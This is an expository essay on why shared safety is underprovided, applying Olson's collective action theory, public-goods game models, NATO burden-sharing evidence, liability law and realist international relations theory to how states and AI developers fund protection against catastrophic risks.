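# Who pays for shared safety? Collective action by states and firms when the benefits are diffuse

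## Why is shared safety underprovided?

Shared safety is protection that many parties enjoy no matter who pays for it. A state that cuts its carbon emissions slows warming for every other state. A laboratory that contains a dangerous virus protects people who have never heard of the laboratory. A company that holds back an artificial intelligence (AI) model until its safeguards work better lowers a risk that its competitors and the public also face. In each case, the party that acts bears most of the cost, while others get most of the benefit. Social scientists call this a collective action problem.

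Most later work starts from the argument in Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act on a common interest, even when they agree on the goal, unless somebody compels them or offers each a separate reward for contributing. Many scholars had assumed that groups act on common interests much as individuals act on personal ones. Olson's plainest evidence was that no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary dues, even though citizens may love their country and depend on its courts and army. Governments rely on taxes instead, and nobody can tax governments in the same way.

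### Public goods and the internalised share

A good is public when nobody can be excluded from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples, and distinguishes them from goods that meet only one of these conditions. A satellite network can refuse non-subscribers even though an extra user takes nothing from the others, while ocean fish are open to all but each catch leaves fewer. Whether exclusion is practical can change. Broadcasting was a textbook public good until scrambling let stations charge their viewers, as Heal (1998) pointed out in *New Strategies for the Provision of Global Public Goods*.

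Public goods are closely tied to externalities, which are harms or benefits that an action brings to people other than the actor. Heal's main example is carbon dioxide. Gas emitted in New York or Beijing spreads around the globe within months, so its concentration is about the same everywhere. That concentration results from billions of separate decisions about heating, transport and power. Each emitter passes nearly all the damage on to others. Each can also free ride, which means enjoying a shared good without helping to provide it, by benefiting from others' cuts while making none.

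Many safety measures are not primarily public goods. When a firm tests its product for defects, it largely protects its own customers, who will pay more for a reliable product and leave if it fails. Blomquist and colleagues observe that AI safety research uses ordinary scarce resources, such as computing power, money and specialists, but its findings tend to spread through the field and help everyone. They also note that some safety work, such as making a system more reliable, improves the system's performance. A developer has a commercial reason to do that work, but much less reason to check whether its model would help a stranger build a weapon, since few of the victims would be its customers.

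Most safety measures therefore lie somewhere between private and public, and the useful quantity is the internalised share, the fraction of a measure's total benefit that goes to the actor who pays for it. Olson called this fraction F. If a measure costs C and is worth V to the group, a member gains from buying it alone when F is greater than C/V. For a measure worth three times its cost, the payer must receive more than a third of the benefit to gain.

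### The linear game

A simple model shows what happens when no actor's share of the benefit is large enough to justify paying. Suppose N actors each decide, without seeing the others' choices, whether to pay 1 for a safety measure. Each payment gives every actor a benefit b, whether or not that actor has paid. Assume that b is less than 1, so a payment returns less to the payer than it costs, and that bN is greater than 1, so the payment is worth more to the group than it costs.

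Suppose each contribution costs the payer 1 and gives every actor a benefit of b, where b is less than 1. If m others pay, an actor nets b(m + 1) − 1 by paying and bm by not paying. Paying therefore leaves the actor worse off by 1 − b, no matter how many others pay.

With ten actors (N = 10), each payment of 1 might give every actor a benefit of 0.3 (b = 0.3). If all ten pay, each receives 3 and spends 1, for a net gain of 2. If nobody pays, each gets 0. If nine pay, each of them nets 1.7, while the one who doesn't pay gets 2.7. An actor who pays alone loses 0.7. Ten self-interested actors who play this game once will therefore all end at 0, although they would all prefer 2. In Olson's terms, each actor internalises one tenth of the group's benefit, and would need to internalise more than a third for paying to be worthwhile.

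If only four of the ten members paid, each would still receive 1.2 and net 0.2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* makes the general point that a subgroup may gain from paying even if nobody else does, but adds that the subgroup cannot punish the free riders by stopping without hurting itself. Here the six free riders would net 1.2 each, six times as much as the four who paid. Any one of the four could also raise its own payoff from 0.2 to 0.9 by dropping out, provided the other three kept paying.

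Olson's best-known conclusion is that larger groups fall further short. The game gives two versions of this, in which the shortfall grows for different reasons. In the first, the actors divide a fixed benefit of 3 per payment. Two actors would receive 1.5 each, more than the cost, so either would pay alone, but ten would receive only 0.3 each. Olson's (2008) dictionary entry, *collective action*, uses this version: each of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit of acting, and each of a million gets a millionth. Safety seldom divides like this, though. A stable climate is worth no less to one country because another has more people. In the second version, each actor's benefit, b, stays at 0.3 as the group grows. The individual's decision does not change, but the group loses more from each refusal: a group of ten loses 3, and a group of a hundred loses 30.

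Olson argued that members of a large group will not contribute out of fear that others would otherwise stop, because nobody notices one missing contribution. Members of a small group do notice, and they can bargain with each other. This matters for AI because there are few frontier developers (the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached). In a small group, one member may also have a large enough stake to pay for safety alone, and members who deal with each other repeatedly can respond to one refusal with another.

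### Dilemma, assurance and chicken

The linear game is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all cooperated. Not every problem of shared safety has this form, and two other games look much like it from outside. All three can arise when two actors, A and B, each choose whether to pay 1. The games differ in how much the payments add to each actor's safety.

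In the prisoner's dilemma below, each payment gives both actors 0.7 each. In the assurance game, one payment alone adds nothing, but two together give each actor 2. In chicken, the first payment gives each actor 2 and the second adds only 0.5 each. A's net payoff comes before B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 0.4, 0.4 | −0.3, 0.7 |
| A does not pay | 0.7, −0.3 | 0, 0 |

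| Assurance game | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| A does not pay | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

| Chicken | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 2 |
| A does not pay | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

An actor should pay when its payment adds more than 1 to its own benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma that never happens. Refusing is better by 0.3 in both columns, so a promise to pay is worth little on its own. Something has to change the payoffs, and a penalty above 0.3 for refusing would do it. (In the game with ten actors the penalty would have to exceed 0.7.)

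In the assurance game, each player prefers to cooperate if the others do and to hold back if they don't. It is stable for both to pay or for neither to pay. No penalty is needed. A will pay if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to pay, so the remedy is anything that gives A good reason to believe this, such as inspection or B paying first. This is harder with many players. Suppose that a measure fails unless all ten actors pay, and each thinks every one of the other nine is 90 percent likely to pay, independently of the rest. The chance that all nine pay is then about 39 percent, so with the same payoffs each actor does better to hold back.

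In chicken, A and B would each rather pay alone than have nobody pay, but each would prefer that the other pay. Their combined payoff is 3 whether one or both pay, but it falls to 0 if each waits for the other. They can prevent that by taking turns, compensating whoever pays, or following a settled rule about whose job it is. An early public commitment to pay helps in the assurance game, but in chicken a player gains by credibly committing to refuse, so early commitment can be used to push the payment onto the other player.

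*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute review by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, also distinguishes situations where individual and collective interests diverge from those where they converge, and finds that cooperation is generally easier when they converge. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. A developer that offers to slow down if its rivals do is describing an assurance game. If it would actually prefer to race ahead while they wait, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement without penalties will fail.

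### How contributions combine

Which game the actors face depends partly on how their contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. This assumption fits cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, since a tonne of carbon dioxide avoided anywhere counts the same. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. Disease surveillance is close to this, because an outbreak that one country misses can spread to all the others. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. Blomquist and colleagues suggest breakthroughs in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) as an example, because one success could serve every developer.

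Hirshleifer found that undersupply is milder under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and worse under the best-shot rule. When the lowest contribution sets the level of safety, an actor who cuts back below the others lowers its own safety by the full amount, because their extra contributions cannot make up the difference. When only the largest contribution counts, everyone except the leader can stop contributing without losing any safety. Weakest-link goods therefore tend to produce assurance games, while best-shot goods tend to produce games of chicken.

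Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, reported that their experiments strongly confirmed the predicted order, with the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. But their players moved in sequence, which probably helped produce this result. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, shows that when one player in a weakest-link game moves first and the other can see the move, only the best of the stable outcomes remains. States and firms, by contrast, often have to act without seeing what the others have done.

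Varian also considers actors whose benefits and costs differ. He compares a system's reliability to the strength of a city wall, which may depend on the builders' total effort or on the wall's lowest point. Under total effort, the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work while the others free ride. Under weakest link, the actor with the lowest ratio sets the level of reliability for everyone. As more actors with differing ratios join, a total-effort system becomes more reliable and a weakest-link system less so. Blomquist and colleagues put part of AI safety in the weakest-link class, arguing that unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. If they are right, Hirshleifer's milder verdict offers little reassurance, because one developer or state that finds caution unusually expensive can lower everyone's safety to its own level.

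The right legal remedy also depends on how individual efforts combine to produce safety. Under total effort, Varian proposes charging the actor who can prevent failure at the lowest cost for everyone else's losses, so that this actor takes the whole benefit of safety into account. In this simple case, the money can safely go to the victims. Full compensation removes their own reason to take care, but the lowest-cost actor should be making all the effort anyway. In a weakest-link system, the same payment would badly undermine safety because the victims' effort is also indispensable. Varian recommends a negligence rule for such systems, under which a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall below it pay.

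### Others, outsiders and later

Free riding is only one reason an actor may pay too little, and writers often fail to separate it from two others. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists several conditions that weaken incentives for safety, including harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and harms to third parties. David Hume did something similar in the eighteenth century. In a passage that Olson quotes, Hume argues that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand cannot, because each would leave the burden to the rest. But he opens the passage with a different problem, the human preference for what is near over what is remote.

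Imagining a world with a single AI developer helps separate the causes. That developer has no one to free ride on, but it may still skip a measure that costs 1 and saves 3 if 2.7 of the saving goes to people outside the company. Even if it would bear the entire loss itself, it may skip the measure because the loss is far off. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a saving of 3 that arrives in thirty years is worth about 0.7 today, which is less than the measure costs. At 3 percent, it is worth about 1.2, which is more than the cost.

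*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives a theoretical example of pure reliance on others. It models a company that builds a general AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the specialist only. The general developer can then invest very little in safety, knowing that the specialist will have to make up the difference. In one worked case, the finished product is less safe than it would have been with no regulation. The result is about incentives in a model and isn't based on data from real firms, but the mechanism doesn't depend on companies being careless or harms being distant.

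*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI hazards, argues that cooperation on AI safety needs commitment over years or decades, while politics runs on shorter timescales. Its example is President Trump's rescission of President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had required companies building powerful AI to share safety details with the government. That example shows a successor undoing a measure rather than a government placing a low value on the future. The two problems reinforce each other, though, because a government that expects a reversal has less reason to take on the burden now.

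Harm to outsiders is the hardest of these problems for the actors to solve among themselves. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models N competing AI labs that share the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab counts only one Nth of the hazard that its own speed adds. A common rule on pace could make the labs count all of the hazard to one another, but Gan does not call the result a social optimum, because the calculation leaves out losses beyond the labs' own stakes. Three labs could stop free riding on one another entirely and still choose a pace too fast for everyone else, unless liability or regulation made them count those losses as well.

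## How much would a state or firm pay for safety on its own?

Olson called a group privileged when at least one member would gain even if it paid the whole cost of a shared good. Such a group will get some of the good without agreement or enforcement. A shipping line with enough vessels might build a lighthouse to protect its own ships, and every fishing boat on the coast would benefit too.

### Privileged groups and NATO

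Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, worked out how much each member of such a group would pay and tested the answer on the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). They treated deterrence as a public good, since forces that deter an attack on one ally can protect another at little extra cost. In their example, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis face the same price for each unit of defence, and each buys until the next unit costs more than it is worth to that country. If Big Atlantis would stop at 100 units and Little Atlantis at 30, Little Atlantis buys none, because Big Atlantis's 100 units already give it more defence than it would have bought.

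This extreme result leaves out how defence spending affects what a country can spend on other things. A large ally that pays for all the defence has less money for everything else, while a small ally with free protection is in effect richer and may spend some of the difference on defence. Both may therefore pay, but the larger ally still bears a bigger share of the cost than of the benefit. A privileged group gets some safety, but usually less than its members would choose together. If another unit of defence costs 10 and is worth 9 to Big Atlantis and 4 to Little Atlantis, neither buys it, although together they would gain 3.

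For the test, Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by the size of their economies in 1964 and by the percentage of national product they spent on defence. The United States, the largest, spent 9.0 percent, and Luxembourg, the smallest, spent 1.7 percent. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, and it was statistically significant. The United States accounted for 60 percent of the members' combined national product and 71 percent of their defence spending.

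The correlation depends heavily on the United States. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.36, which could easily be chance among 13 countries. Excluding Portugal raises the correlation to 0.73. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 percent of it on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser mention its campaign against the independence movement in Angola as an example of military spending for purely national ends.

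NATO's shared depots and pipelines provide better evidence. Members paid for these by negotiated percentages, so each ally compared its share of the cost of any addition with its share of the benefit. Here the pattern reversed, and larger members devoted a smaller share of their national income to the projects (a correlation of −0.54). The United States had 63 percent of the members' combined income and paid 37 percent of the bill. Cost sharing may not explain all of this, because the facilities stood in continental Europe and eventually belonged to the host countries, which gave some smaller members a private reason to contribute.

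Boyer (1990), in *A simple and untraditional analysis of western alliance burden‐sharing*, identified four assumptions behind the original model: that defence is a pure public good, that allies decide what to spend without consulting each other, that an alliance produces only one public good, and that all members produce it equally efficiently. Most later criticism focused on the first assumption. Portugal's forces illustrate the problem with it, since an army can serve both the alliance and its own government.

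Olson and Zeckhauser had noticed this themselves, and drew the odd conclusion that allies who distrust each other may maintain larger forces than allies who agree. They also doubted that bargaining would shift the burden onto small members, because a large ally that threatened to stop paying would lose the most by carrying out the threat.

### The same risk for a state and a firm

How much a state or firm will pay on its own for protection against a global catastrophe depends on how much it could lose. Suppose a measure would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by 1 in 10,000. Government agencies price such reductions using the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of death. At a value of $10 million, the average person would pay $1,000 for this reduction. A state with 330 million people, roughly the population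 of the United States, should pay up to $330 billion for the measure, even if no other country contributes. A firm worth $1 trillion that can lose only its own value should pay up to $100 million.

If all 8 billion people put the same value on their lives, the measure would be worth $8 trillion. (The real figure would be lower, because people in poorer countries can afford to pay less.) The state's internalised share is then about 4 percent, and the firm's is about one eighty-thousandth. The state would buy the measure at $200 billion but refuse it at $1 trillion, although the world would gain at either price. The firm would refuse it even at $200 million.

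### Estimates for national governments

Economists and philosophers have tried to replace these round numbers with better ones. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of gross domestic product (GDP) a society should spend to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. He counts only the lives of people already alive. In his model, one representative person divides income between consumption and safety, and spending on safety lowers the probability of a single extinction event at the end of the period. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

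s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years divided by one year's consumption. Jones values those years at $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. For a rough lower bound, Jones multiplies this 180 by an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent. The result is 1.8 percent, so the society should spend a little under 1.8 percent of GDP.

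His full model gives much larger numbers. In the baseline, the risk of extinction at the end of ten years is 1 percent. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the best policy is to spend 8.3 percent.

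Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including an initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. On average, the society should spend 8.1 percent of GDP. It should spend at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs, but nothing in 33 percent, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars removes, so Jones had to assume a range for effectiveness, and the results are sensitive to it.

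Jones's model also implies that the payer's size matters, although he doesn't use it for that purpose. He shows that spending is worthwhile only if its overall effectiveness, multiplied by what people would pay to remove the risk, is greater than 1. In the baseline this product is about 3. A country with the same income per person but a fifth of the population, facing the same global risk with nobody else paying, would get only a fifth as much safety from the same percentage of its income. The product would fall to 0.6, so the country should spend nothing. As in the Atlantis example, a small state may do best to pay nothing for something its citizens value highly.

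In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from a list of policies for the US government that includes vaccine prototypes, better protective equipment, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, steps to reduce nuclear risk, and research on AI safety. They expect the whole programme to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They use estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord to derive a chance of about 1.85 percent per decade that AI, an engineered pandemic or nuclear war kills at least 5 billion people. They judge that the programme would lower this chance by at least 0.1 percentage points.

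Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves an expected 181,500 lives. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range used by the US Department of Transportation. They assume that the government pays all the costs now and gets the benefit only after ten years, discounted at 7 percent a year. Even so, the programme is worth $646 billion to the United States, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today. US officials in the 1980s similarly expected controls on ozone-depleting chemicals to benefit the country by far more than they cost.

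The weak point is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds that fit the available evidence, and to accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. On their other assumptions, the programme breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so the margin for error is modest. Their best guess is 0.5 points, which would return more than five times the cost.

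The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that the world does too little to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. His reasons were that reducing this risk is a global public good and that most of the people who would benefit haven't been born. The national estimates support part of this. Shulman and Thornley observe that a measure costing $1 trillion for the same 0.1-point reduction would be too expensive for the United States alone, on their cautious assumptions, but worthwhile for a coalition. When Jones adds a future population as large as the present one, his baseline rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

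But governments also spend far less than their own citizens' interests would justify. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risk from AI below $100 million a year, based on an estimate for 2020. Even if spending is now several times higher, it is tiny compared with a programme of $40 billion a year. Free riding on other countries doesn't explain this gap well, because no other country was paying for a comparable programme.

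### Why governments pay less than they should

A government doesn't automatically share its state's interest in safety. As Shulman and Thornley point out, a citizen who campaigns against catastrophic risks bears much of the cost but gets a tiny part of the benefit, and politicians gain little support by warning of dangers that few voters know about. Olson's collective action problem therefore also arises within the state, because citizens must organise before their government will act.

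Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, measured how American voters respond to disaster prevention. They combined county results from the 1988 to 2004 presidential elections with records of federal disaster spending and of damage from storms, floods, fires and earthquakes. Relief spending included payments to farmers for lost crops and help for towns clearing debris. Preparedness spending included flood control and hurricane planning. Their statistical model compared each county with itself over time and removed nationwide swings, so that a national landslide or a county's lasting loyalty to one party wouldn't distort the result.

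Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not detectably for preparedness. When Healy and Malhotra repeated their analysis leaving out one election at a time, the estimated effect of preparedness on the party's vote stayed near zero or slightly below it, well within the margin of error. Over roughly the same period, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

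Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, more than $7 of it within a single election cycle. The estimate is not from an experiment, and preparedness money tends to go to places that disasters have recently struck, where damage would probably have fallen anyway. A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending was associated with a 0.134 percent fall in damage, or 0.106 percent after controlling for earlier damage and relief.

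Impatience alone is unlikely to explain why voters ignored savings that arrived so soon. Healy and Malhotra suggest several other reasons. Relief is often paid to particular households, while a flood barrier protects a whole district. Voters can see a relief cheque but not the damage that a barrier prevented. If the flood comes years later, the president who paid for the barrier may have left office.

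All of these obstacles are larger for a catastrophe that has never happened. Floods return often enough for a county to learn which defences work, but voters have no such record for engineered pandemics or advanced AI. A government could spend $40 billion a year, successfully prevent a catastrophe, and still have no visible result to show voters at the next election.

### Why firms pay even less

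A firm has another reason to underpay for safety, because a court cannot collect more than the firm owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) models how potential injurers behave when their assets are worth less than the harm they might do. The title refers to cases in which a party that causes harm cannot pay the full amount for which a court finds it liable.

Suppose the same firm, worth $1 trillion, could cause an accident that does $10 trillion of damage. A safety measure that reduces the chance of this accident by 1 in 10,000 prevents $1 billion of expected harm. The firm's own expected loss falls by only $100 million, because it would be bankrupt after paying a tenth of the damages, and limited liability protects its shareholders' other property. The firm would therefore refuse to spend $200 million on the measure, even though the measure would return five times its cost.

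Varian proposes making the actor who can prevent failure at the lowest cost pay for everyone's losses. That fails here because the actor can't pay them. A negligence rule can work better. Suppose the chance of the accident is 1 percent without the measure, and a court would hold the firm liable only if it had left the measure out. Leaving it out then exposes the firm to a 1 percent chance of losing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $10 billion. The measure costs $200 million and removes that liability, so the firm adopts it. But the court must know which precautions to require, and for a new technology it may learn this only after the accident.

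Judgment-proof firms can also take too much care. A firm facing bankruptcy pays for precautions partly with money that its victims would otherwise have collected, so precautions seem cheaper to the firm than they are. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this can lead to excessive care when precautions make an accident less likely, but never when they only make it less severe. The effect is small for rare catastrophes. If the chance of an accident is 1 percent, the prospect of bankruptcy makes care about 1 percent cheaper to the firm, while in the example above the firm ignores nine tenths of the harm.

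Governments can require firms to hold more assets or buy liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such rules can improve incentives but may shut out firms that ought to operate but have few assets. It also finds that compulsory insurance encourages care only when insurers can observe how careful the firm is.

### Do AI developers carry enough of the risk themselves?

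Some people argue that AI developers need little outside pressure, because a catastrophe would destroy their companies and kill their founders, employees and families. The argument has some force for accidents that a developer could survive. If a model causes $5 billion of damage and a court traces it to the developer, a firm worth $1 trillion can pay in full, and it will probably lose customers as well.

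Fear of death adds little to what a firm's owner would spend to prevent larger disasters. A founder who owns a tenth of the $1 trillion firm might pay $10 million of his own money to reduce his risk of death by 1 in 10,000, which is ten thousand times what the average American in the earlier example would pay. Since he bears only a tenth of what the firm spends, concern for his own life would justify spending up to $100 million of the firm's money. The threat to the firm's value justifies another $100 million. He should therefore approve spending up to $200 million on a reduction in risk that is worth $330 billion to his country's citizens.

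The argument is better if it also accounts for the benefits of AI, most of which developers don't capture. Patients and customers usually gain more from new medicines and cheaper services than they pay for them. If a developer received 1 percent of the benefits of moving faster and bore 1 percent of the harm, it would choose the same speed as a planner who weighed the benefits and harms to everyone. Bearing a small share of the harm leads a developer to be reckless only if it receives a larger share of the benefits.

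Competition tends to produce this imbalance. Suppose a developer earns an extra $10 billion by launching a model one month early, and the early launch raises the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000. The expected loss to the firm and its founder is equivalent to $200 million, so they launch. Their country's citizens would come out ahead only if other people gained more than $320 billion from having the model a month sooner. Much of the $10 billion may be revenue taken from rivals, which is no gain to society. And if a rival would launch a similar model anyway, a developer that waits gives up the money but removes only part of the danger. Jones, whose model contains no separate companies, says that the actions of AI labs have huge effects on others and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

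The conclusion changes if the risk is much smaller. At 1 in 10 million, the early launch would cost the country's citizens the equivalent of $330 million, and the benefits could easily be larger. Developers who move fast may believe the risk is this low. Shulman and Thornley warn that, other things being equal, the developers most likely to deploy a dangerous system are those who most underestimate the danger. A developer that made this mistake could still launch even if it had to pay for all the harm, so making it liable for more of the damage would do little unless it also got better evidence about the risk.

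## Do rivalry and anarchy stop states from cooperating?

A state may gain from a safety measure and still refuse it because a rival would gain more. Models of free riding leave this out, since each actor in them considers only its own net gain. Neorealists think states would endanger themselves by ignoring rivals' gains. Their theory explains state behavior mainly by anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements, and by the distribution of power. Kenneth Waltz set out the theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), and later realists worked out what it implies for cooperation.

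### From anarchy to the fear of cheating

In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) derives the theory from five assumptions. No government stands above states. Every state can do the others some harm. No state can be certain of another's present or future intentions. States want above all to survive. They think strategically about how to do so, though often with poor information. Mearsheimer stresses that survival is a defensive aim, and that states compete because of all five assumptions together, not any single one. A state that others could attack, and that has nobody to call for help, must treat the others with suspicion and provide for its own safety, which Waltz called self-help. States can still form alliances, but an ally may later become an enemy.

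States in this position fear being cheated. A state that disarms while its rival secretly builds weapons may not get a second chance, because military strength can shift quickly. A company cheated by a supplier loses money but can find another supplier.

The history of arms control shows this fear is reasonable. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares several security agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) between Washington and Moscow was much stricter. Inspectors could visit suspect sites at short notice. At certain facilities they stayed around the clock and checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item the treaty limited.

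Inspection works only while both sides allow it. Russia halted on-site inspections under a later treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads, but each had lost much of its ability to check whether the other was doing so.

Mearsheimer accepts that rivals sometimes cooperate, and he cites the superpowers' arms control treaties as proof. He thinks such deals must ease both sides' fears of cheating and roughly match the existing distribution of power. Institutionalists such as Keohane and Martin also assume that states are self-interested and that no one enforces their agreements, but they expect more cooperation where states have significant common interests.

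### Relative gains

Suppose inspectors could rule out cheating completely. Waltz argued that an insecure state would still ask which side gains more from the deal, because a rival could use its larger gain to threaten the state later. What a state gains compared with its rival is its relative gain. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, made this the centre of the realist case against the institutionalists. He expressed a state's view of a deal as

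U = V − k(W − V),

where V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between them.

A deal might be worth 3 to one state and 5 to its rival, a gap of 2. If k, the weight the first state gives to that gap, is 1, its utility is 3 − 1 × 2 = 1, and it accepts. If k is 2, its utility is 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, and it refuses, forgoing a gain of 3. It is indifferent when k is 1.5.

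The rival could make the deal acceptable to the first state by giving it part of the rival's gain. At k = 2, a transfer of 0.5 changes the gains to 3.5 and 4.5, and the first state's utility rises to 1.5. A transfer slightly above 0.2 would be enough. Concern for relative gains therefore blocks a deal mainly when the states can't divide the benefits or compensate for them elsewhere.

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons ran into this problem. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of fissionable materials and all dangerous nuclear activity. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had an interest in avoiding an arms race, but only the United States already knew how to build the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz,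 2025), conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American nuclear dominance.

Grieco says that a state will refuse or limit cooperation if it expects its partners to gain relatively more. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) shows that his formula doesn't imply this. The formula takes the state's own gain and subtracts the gap between its partner's gain and its own, multiplied by a weight, k. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it should accept even though its partner gains more than twice as much.

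Whether a state accepts a deal then depends on k. Grieco held that k is above zero even between allies, but a state with a small positive k could still accept a very unequal deal. Nobody has a reliable way to measure k before a negotiation. If an analyst infers a high k from a state's refusal, the formula only redescribes the refusal.

### How many rivals, and can they use force?

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, challenged the assumption that two states compare their gains only with each other. In Grieco's terms, suppose the state that gains 3 worries equally about its partner, which gains 5, and a third state, which gains nothing. It is then ahead of its rivals' average gain of 2.5. At k = 2 its utility is 3 − 2 × (2.5 − 3) = 4, compared with −1 when it worried only about its partner. The third state has fallen behind both of the others, so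 it has a reason to seek a deal of its own.

Snidal argues that when there are more states of similar size, concern for relative gains is a weaker reason to refuse to cooperate and can even be a reason to join. The argument is weakest when two states are far stronger than the rest and care mostly about each other, as in the Cold War. The United States and China are close to this position in AI.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, questioned the inference that anarchy makes states care about relative gains. The states in his model care only about their own welfare, but one that gains more from a deal may be able to use the advantage in a war. Cooperation collapses when the losses from fighting would be low enough to make war a real option, but becomes possible when they would be so high that neither side would attack. Anarchy is the same in both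 cases, so it can't explain the difference alone.

This helps explain why countries with no prospect of war between them, such as Canada and the United States, can sign trade deals without much concern about who gains more. Nuclear weapons make war between major powers extremely damaging for both sides. But if advanced AI let one state disarm another without suffering retaliation, even a small lead could become dangerous, and rivals would again have good reason to care about who gains more.

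### The security dilemma

Mearsheimer assumes that every state can harm the others, but the harm it can do depends on the weapons it has. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, examined what happens when a state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. The others arm in response, and all may end up poorer and less secure even though none wanted to attack. He argued that this security dilemma is severe in some conditions and almost absent in others.

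Whether rivalry and anarchy stop states from cooperating depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier. Suppose two states have 100 units of force each, and a defender can hold off an attacker twice its size. Each state needs only 50 units to be safe. If one of them adds 20 units, the other needs 60 and can ignore the increase. Now suppose an attacker can defeat a defender twice its size. Each state then needs more than 200 units to be safe against the other's 100, so they can never both be safe. Any increase by one side forces a larger increase by the other.

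Cooperation under anarchy also depends on whether states can tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. Border fortifications protect a state without threatening its neighbour, but a state that builds tanks may intend only to defend itself and its neighbour can't know this. When defence is easier than attack and looks different from it, states that want only security can be secure under anarchy.

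Glaser (1994–95), in *Realists as Optimists*, argued from realists' own premises that states should sometimes cooperate. He accepted that states live under anarchy, must help themselves and can't be sure of one another's motives, but denied that this makes competition the safer choice. A state that joins an arms race may lose it. Even if it keeps up, its weapons may frighten its rival into more dangerous behaviour. If it signs an arms control agreement instead, its rival may cheat. A state that cares about its own survival should compare these risks, and will sometimes find that cooperation is the best form of self-help. Glaser called this view contingent realism.

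Glaser also thought that states can learn something about each other's intentions from their willingness to limit offensive weapons. A state that wants only security loses little by accepting limits, while one that plans to attack loses a great deal, so acceptance is some evidence of peaceful aims. It is not proof, because a patient aggressor might accept the limits for a while.

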